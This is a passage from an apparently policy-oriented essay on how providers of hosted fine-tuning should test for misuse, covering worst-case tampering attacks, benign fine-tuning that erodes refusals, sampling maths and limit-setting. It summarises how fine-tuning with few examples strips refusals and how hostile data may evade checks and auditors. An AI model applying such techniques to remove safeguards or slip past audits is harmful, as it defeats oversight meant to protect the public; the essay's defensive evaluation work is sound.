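One successful attempt at misuse may also be enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A customer who can't download a modified model could still put it behind a website and let other people use it until the host noticed. The company's policy is to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities before deployment, and the worst-case study of gpt-oss contributed to its decision to release that model.

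*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for testing the worst case. It borrows the engineering principle that testers should put a safety-critical system under at least as much stress as it will meet in use. Engineers design buildings, for example, to bear several times their expected load. Testing a language model with prompts alone falls short of that standard, because the model may be capable of worse behaviour than the testers find. The paper therefore recommends that testers also alter the model itself, including models that customers can fine-tune online.

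The researchers tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Almost all came from eight "unlearning" methods, which were meant to make the model forget biology that could help with weapons. The researchers attacked each version with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, then measured how many biology questions it could answer. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, one with LoRA and one on all the weights, matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Team members at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also used prompt attacks that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 versions.

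A single strong test can therefore cover many weaker attacks. A provider that fine-tunes its own model as an attacker would also learn roughly how much customers could extract through prompts. The experiments do not directly show that a strong fine-tuning attack covers every weaker fine-tuning job, although this seems likely when both aim at the same capability. They also used only one small model and its variants.

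Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers of open-weight models to track the "upper envelope", meaning the most that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. They would let developers assess closed models as deployed, with refusal training and monitoring in place. This second approach suits hosted fine-tuning poorly, because the customer's data partly determine how the deployed model behaves. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, itself notes that online fine-tuning can override a closed model's guardrails. It would be more consistent to assess a model offered for hosted fine-tuning by the most that a customer could extract through the service.

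### Objections to worst-case testing

The obvious objection to testing the worst permitted modification is that nobody can find it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls exhaustive testing of fine-tuning and similar attacks "computationally prohibitive". Even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and researchers do not yet know which combinations are redundant. A modest grid of 20 datasets, five learning rates, four batch sizes and five random seeds requires 2,000 jobs. Saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs produces 10,000 models.

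This is a good reason not to call the worst result found "the worst case", but the result is still useful. If the tester's best attack produces a dangerous model, the provider knows it has a problem. If every attack fails, the provider has only a lower limit and must decide how far above it the true maximum might be. OpenAI accepts this and regards any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that the purpose of testing is to set an upper limit, which testers can do by adding a safety buffer for what better elicitation would achieve. The provider will be guessing at the size of that buffer unless it records how much its own scores rise as its methods improve.

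Some evidence also suggests that the search is easier than the number of combinations makes it seem. When Che and colleagues compared the results of all 11 attacks on the 65 versions, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. If that holds for other models and subjects, a provider could run a few well-chosen attacks and learn most of what a much longer list would show.

If testing can't settle whether a model is dangerous, a provider can treat it as though it were. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards, even though it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

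Cost is a more manageable objection. Attacks can need little training. Che and colleagues used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and recovered more than 30 percentage points of the "forgotten" performance from every method that had left the model generally useful. Casper and colleagues think even attacks with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A study like OpenAI's of gpt-oss is expensive, but a provider needs one only for each starting model, not for each customer. OpenAI also distinguishes between cheap tests that it can repeat often and occasional "deeper dives" that check whether the cheap tests are reliable. Within a search, testers could likewise screen thousands of modified models cheaply and study only the most worrying few in depth.

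Critics can also object that providers already know the result of worst-case testing. According to Casper and colleagues, anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. If so, models will nearly always fail a test of whether the worst permitted job removes refusals, and a provider that required a pass could almost never offer fine-tuning.

I'd therefore change the question. A provider can assume that a hostile customer will remove the model's refusals, and ask what the model could then do. The answer isn't known in advance. OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below the High level even after losing nearly all its refusals, but a stronger model might reach it. The assumption also saves money, because testers no longer have to search for the most efficient way to remove refusals.

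Finally, a worst-case test doesn't show how much a service adds to the tools attackers already have. Like NIST, Tse and colleagues recommend measuring this marginal risk, and they note that most current evaluations don't do so systematically. For a hosted service, the natural comparison is with the best open-weight model that an attacker could fine-tune without limits. For the comparison to be fair, the tester has to fine-tune both models.

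### The case for testing typical jobs

Accidental harm is probably much more common than deliberate harm, because most customers don't want to do damage. In a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Fraser and colleagues call the loss of safety through harmless data a "critical failure mode", because fine-tuning is widespread and most well-meaning developers probably don't know they are deploying a less safe model. They also mention malicious customers, so they are not arguing that testers should ignore deliberate harm.

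A customer who checks only a fine-tuned model's accuracy may not notice that it has become less safe. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-3B model trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused on one standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. After the training, it would explain how to make illegal substances. A small dataset can also weaken safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks on a Llama 3 model to 75.4%.

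A larger model may not offer much protection either. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, the original Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 for safety and a medical version scored 4.85. The drop was smaller for the 8-billion-weight model, from 5.60 to 4.50.

These examples concern harmful requests, which a worst-case test of refusals would cover. Other accidental failures involve no harmful request. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six measures of clinical safety, including how well it coped with contradictory information and whether its answers varied with a patient's demographic group. Testing whether a model will help build a biological weapon would not reveal that a hospital's assistant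 had begun to treat some groups of patients differently.

Typical jobs are hard to define because even medical fine-tuning affects safety differently across model families. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), it consistently improved safety in the UltraMedical models but reduced it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. If a provider had tested only one of these as its example of a medical job, its conclusion would have depended on that choice. A provider needs to test a sample of real jobs, or at least a varied set of simulated ones.

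Typical jobs can also contribute to severe risks. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity could produce dangerous capabilities as a by-product. For example, a drug company might train a model to plan chemical syntheses for legitimate reasons and produce one that would also help a poisoner. A survey of typical jobs should therefore include quick capability tests of models fine-tuned by customers in such fields.

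### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe a service that receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them from customers who want to misuse the model. A model counts as "bad" if fine-tuning has seriously weakened its refusals.

| | Ordinary jobs | Hostile jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 9,990 | 10 |
| Chance that a job produces a bad model | 2% | 80% |
| Expected number of bad models | 199.8 | 8 |

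Ordinary customers produce about 25 times as many bad models as hostile ones. Suppose a bad model from an ordinary job does an average amount of harm a, and one from a hostile job does an average amount b. Hostile jobs cause more harm in total if

8 × b > 199.8 × a, or b ÷ a > 25 (approximately).

A ratio of 25 is not very high. Most people who use a company's customer-service assistant will never ask it for anything harmful, so losing its refusals may matter little. However, someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals presumably intends to use the modified model.

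For severe harm, the comparison becomes very lopsided. Let each bad model from an ordinary job cause $10,000 of harm, which makes about $2 million in total. Let each hostile model have a probability p of causing a $200 billion disaster. The eight hostile models then do more expected harm if

8 × p × $200 billion > $2 million,

which is true whenever p is greater than about one in 800,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence. A provider would do better to test whether the model is capable of contributing to such a disaster in the first place, because p is close to zero if it isn't.

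The break-even ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about 250 if there is either one hostile job instead of ten, or if ordinary jobs go wrong 20% of the time, which may be closer to the truth for some datasets. Checks lower the ratio because they catch careless customers more easily than deceptive ones. If a final test stopped 90% of the bad ordinary models and an auditor stopped 56% of the bad hostile ones (the best rate in the auditing study), about 20 ordinary and 3.5 hostile models would remain, and the ratio would fall to less than 6.

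Additional spending on testing may prevent more harm if it targets the smaller source of harm. If a provider can prevent most accidental losses by recommending a lower learning rate, a cheap survey of ordinary jobs could prevent a lot of harm even if hostile jobs cause most of the total.

### How many jobs to sample

Suppose a fraction p of all jobs go wrong in some way, and a provider tests n jobs at random. The chance that it sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it needs this to be no more than 0.05, so

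n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Using the same formula in reverse, a provider that tests n jobs and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication.

| Failure rate | Jobs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
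|---|---|
| 2% (1 in 50) | 149 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 |

A sample of 150 jobs would therefore probably reveal the accidental failures in the worked example. With 1,000 jobs, a provider could estimate the 2% rate to within about one percentage point. But it would need to sample about 3,000 jobs to see even one case of a failure that affects 1 job in 1,000, which is how often hostile jobs occur in the example.

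These figures are correct only if the test catches every bad model. If it catches only 56% of them, the provider needs to test about 5,300 jobs instead of 3,000. Finding one bad model does not remove the others. A random sample of 3,000 from the 10,000 jobs would include three of the ten hostile ones on average, leaving seven untested.

Hostile jobs are rare and audits are fairly cheap, so it makes more sense to audit every job than a sample. Egler and colleagues told their auditor to check whether the model refused harmful requests, gave answers specific enough to cause real harm, or responded harmfully to harmless requests, and whether any misbehaviour spread to other subjects. The same audit could therefore catch both hostile jobs and accidental failures, though it would still miss a large share of the hostile ones.

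Providers should also be careful when they combine limits from the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such probabilities compounds their pessimism. If a provider submits 300 hostile test files to its data check and 300 bad models to its final test, and none get through either, the rule gives an upper limit of 1% for each stage. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for both together if the stages fail independently, which is more cautious than the 95% level requires. In practice, the bigger worry is that the stages may not fail independently, since a file designed to evade the data check may well produce a model that evades the final test.

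A single model can also have rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. Their method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with more prompts. It made useful predictions for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. A provider could use this method on a few widely used fine-tuned models, but it is an open question whether something similar would predict rare failures among fine-tuning jobs.

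### A combined plan

This arithmetic is a reason to divide testing by type of harm. The provider would run worst-case tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm, sample ordinary jobs for accidental harm, and repeat the relevant tests when it changes what customers may do.

For the worst-case tests, the provider would start with a version of its strongest fine-tunable model that doesn't refuse requests. It would then train that model for dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack, using the best data and methods available to a capable customer within the service's limits. Finally, it would test the trained model, giving it good tools and several attempts per task. If the score stays well below the dangerous level, the provider doesn't need to depend on imperfect data checks to prevent a catastrophe. If the score is close to that level, the provider can tighten its limits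 or restrict access. If the model without refusals is already too dangerous before any further training, limits on fine-tuning settings won't solve the problem, and the provider has to decide whether to restrict fine-tuning of that model to trusted customers.

The survey of ordinary jobs would measure problems such as lost refusals, biased or inaccurate answers in the customer's field, and strange answers to everyday questions. A host can test models that its customers have already trained, without paying to train them again. It should sample each main customer group and fine-tuning method separately, because a problem that affects a fifth of medical jobs could barely show in an overall average. A developer that doesn't run the service would have to train imitations of customers' models or get results from the host. If it trains imitations, it also has to choose between training on more datasets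 and repeating each run more times. Fraser and colleagues suggest that five runs of one model may be more informative than single runs of five models, at least when the aim is to show that one model is safer than another.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. This rule would suit hosted services well. Material changes there would include a higher limit on data or epochs, a new training method, tools that the model can use during training, and a new starting model for customers to fine-tune. A higher token limit would call for new tests of added knowledge but probably not of refusals, which a customer could already remove under the old limit.

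Providers should compare each new limit with the last one they tested, rather than the previous limit, because small increases compound. If a provider skipped retesting whenever a limit rose by 20% or less, five 20% rises would multiply the limit by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, without a new test.

Under this plan, a provider could still misjudge which harms are severe and leave one out of the worst-case tests. The survey reveals accidental harm only after some customers have deployed the models, unless the provider runs imitations of typical jobs first. A provider could also use a reassuring survey to distract from a worrying worst-case result, so it would be better to report the two separately than to combine them into one score.

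### Setting limits from test results

Limits have so far come before tests, but a provider could run the tests first and then choose limits that keep the worst result acceptable. It would decide what score counts as dangerous, subtract a margin for attacks its testers missed, and limit the amount of training so that the highest score stays below the resulting threshold.

Suppose the dangerous score on a biology test is 60 and the provider chooses a margin of 10. The model may then score no more than 50 after any tested attack. All the attacks start from a version of the model without refusals.

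| Total token passes over all jobs in a chain | Highest score from any attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 30 million | 43 |
| 100 million | 48 |
| 300 million | 57 |
| 2 billion | 68 |

The provider would set a limit of 100 million token passes for the whole chain. It couldn't choose 300 million, even though the score there was 57 and the dangerous score is 60, because a slightly better attack might exceed 60. With a margin of only 2, the provider could choose 300 million based on the same results, so the choice of margin can matter as much as the tests.

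This works only if the danger rises with something the provider can limit, so it suits the risk that fine-tuning adds knowledge better than the risk that it removes refusals or brings out hidden abilities. The tests must also cover combinations of settings, because a higher learning rate or a better dataset might achieve with 100 million token passes what the provider's own attack achieved with 300 million.

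### Permitting only what has been tested

A provider could go further and allow only jobs within the range it has tested. This is a reasonable rule for numerical settings. If the testers never tried more than 10 epochs, the service can reject a job with 50 without affecting most customers. A customer with an unusual need could ask for an exception, and the provider could run extra tests before agreeing.

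The rule is much harder to apply to data, because nearly every customer's file is new. A strict version would let customers train only on datasets the provider had already approved, which would defeat the purpose of a service for customers' own data. A looser version would allow new files of a familiar kind, such as examples for sorting complaints into categories, and require a review for anything else. But the experiments on bad car advice showed that a familiar-looking file can still have unexpected effects, so this version would offer less assurance than the rule's name suggests.

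Customers with unusual data would lose most. Tse and colleagues say the benefits of open-weight models include adapting them to languages with little training text, regional needs and specialised professional work that large developers may not prioritise. Hosted fine-tuning offers some of the same benefits to people who can't run a large model themselves. A provider is unlikely to test a Kashmiri legal assistant in advance, so the people who most need to adapt a model could be the last to get permission. Some would use open-weight models instead, with no host to screen the data or shut down a dangerous model.

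Researchers would also lose access. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that exposed weaknesses to fine-tuning used online services. Under a strict rule, the provider would have rejected the harmful files in the 2023 experiments, and the public might have learned much later how easily ten examples can remove refusals. Casper and colleagues also describe online fine-tuning as a possible step before a developer releases a model's weights. A developer doing this will usually want to leave the training data unrestricted to see how people would misuse the model.

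Staged access could reduce these drawbacks. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then the company broadened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A fine-tuning service could similarly give vetted researchers wide limits from the start and keep new customers within the tested range. The researchers' results would help the provider decide which limits it could safely raise for everyone else.
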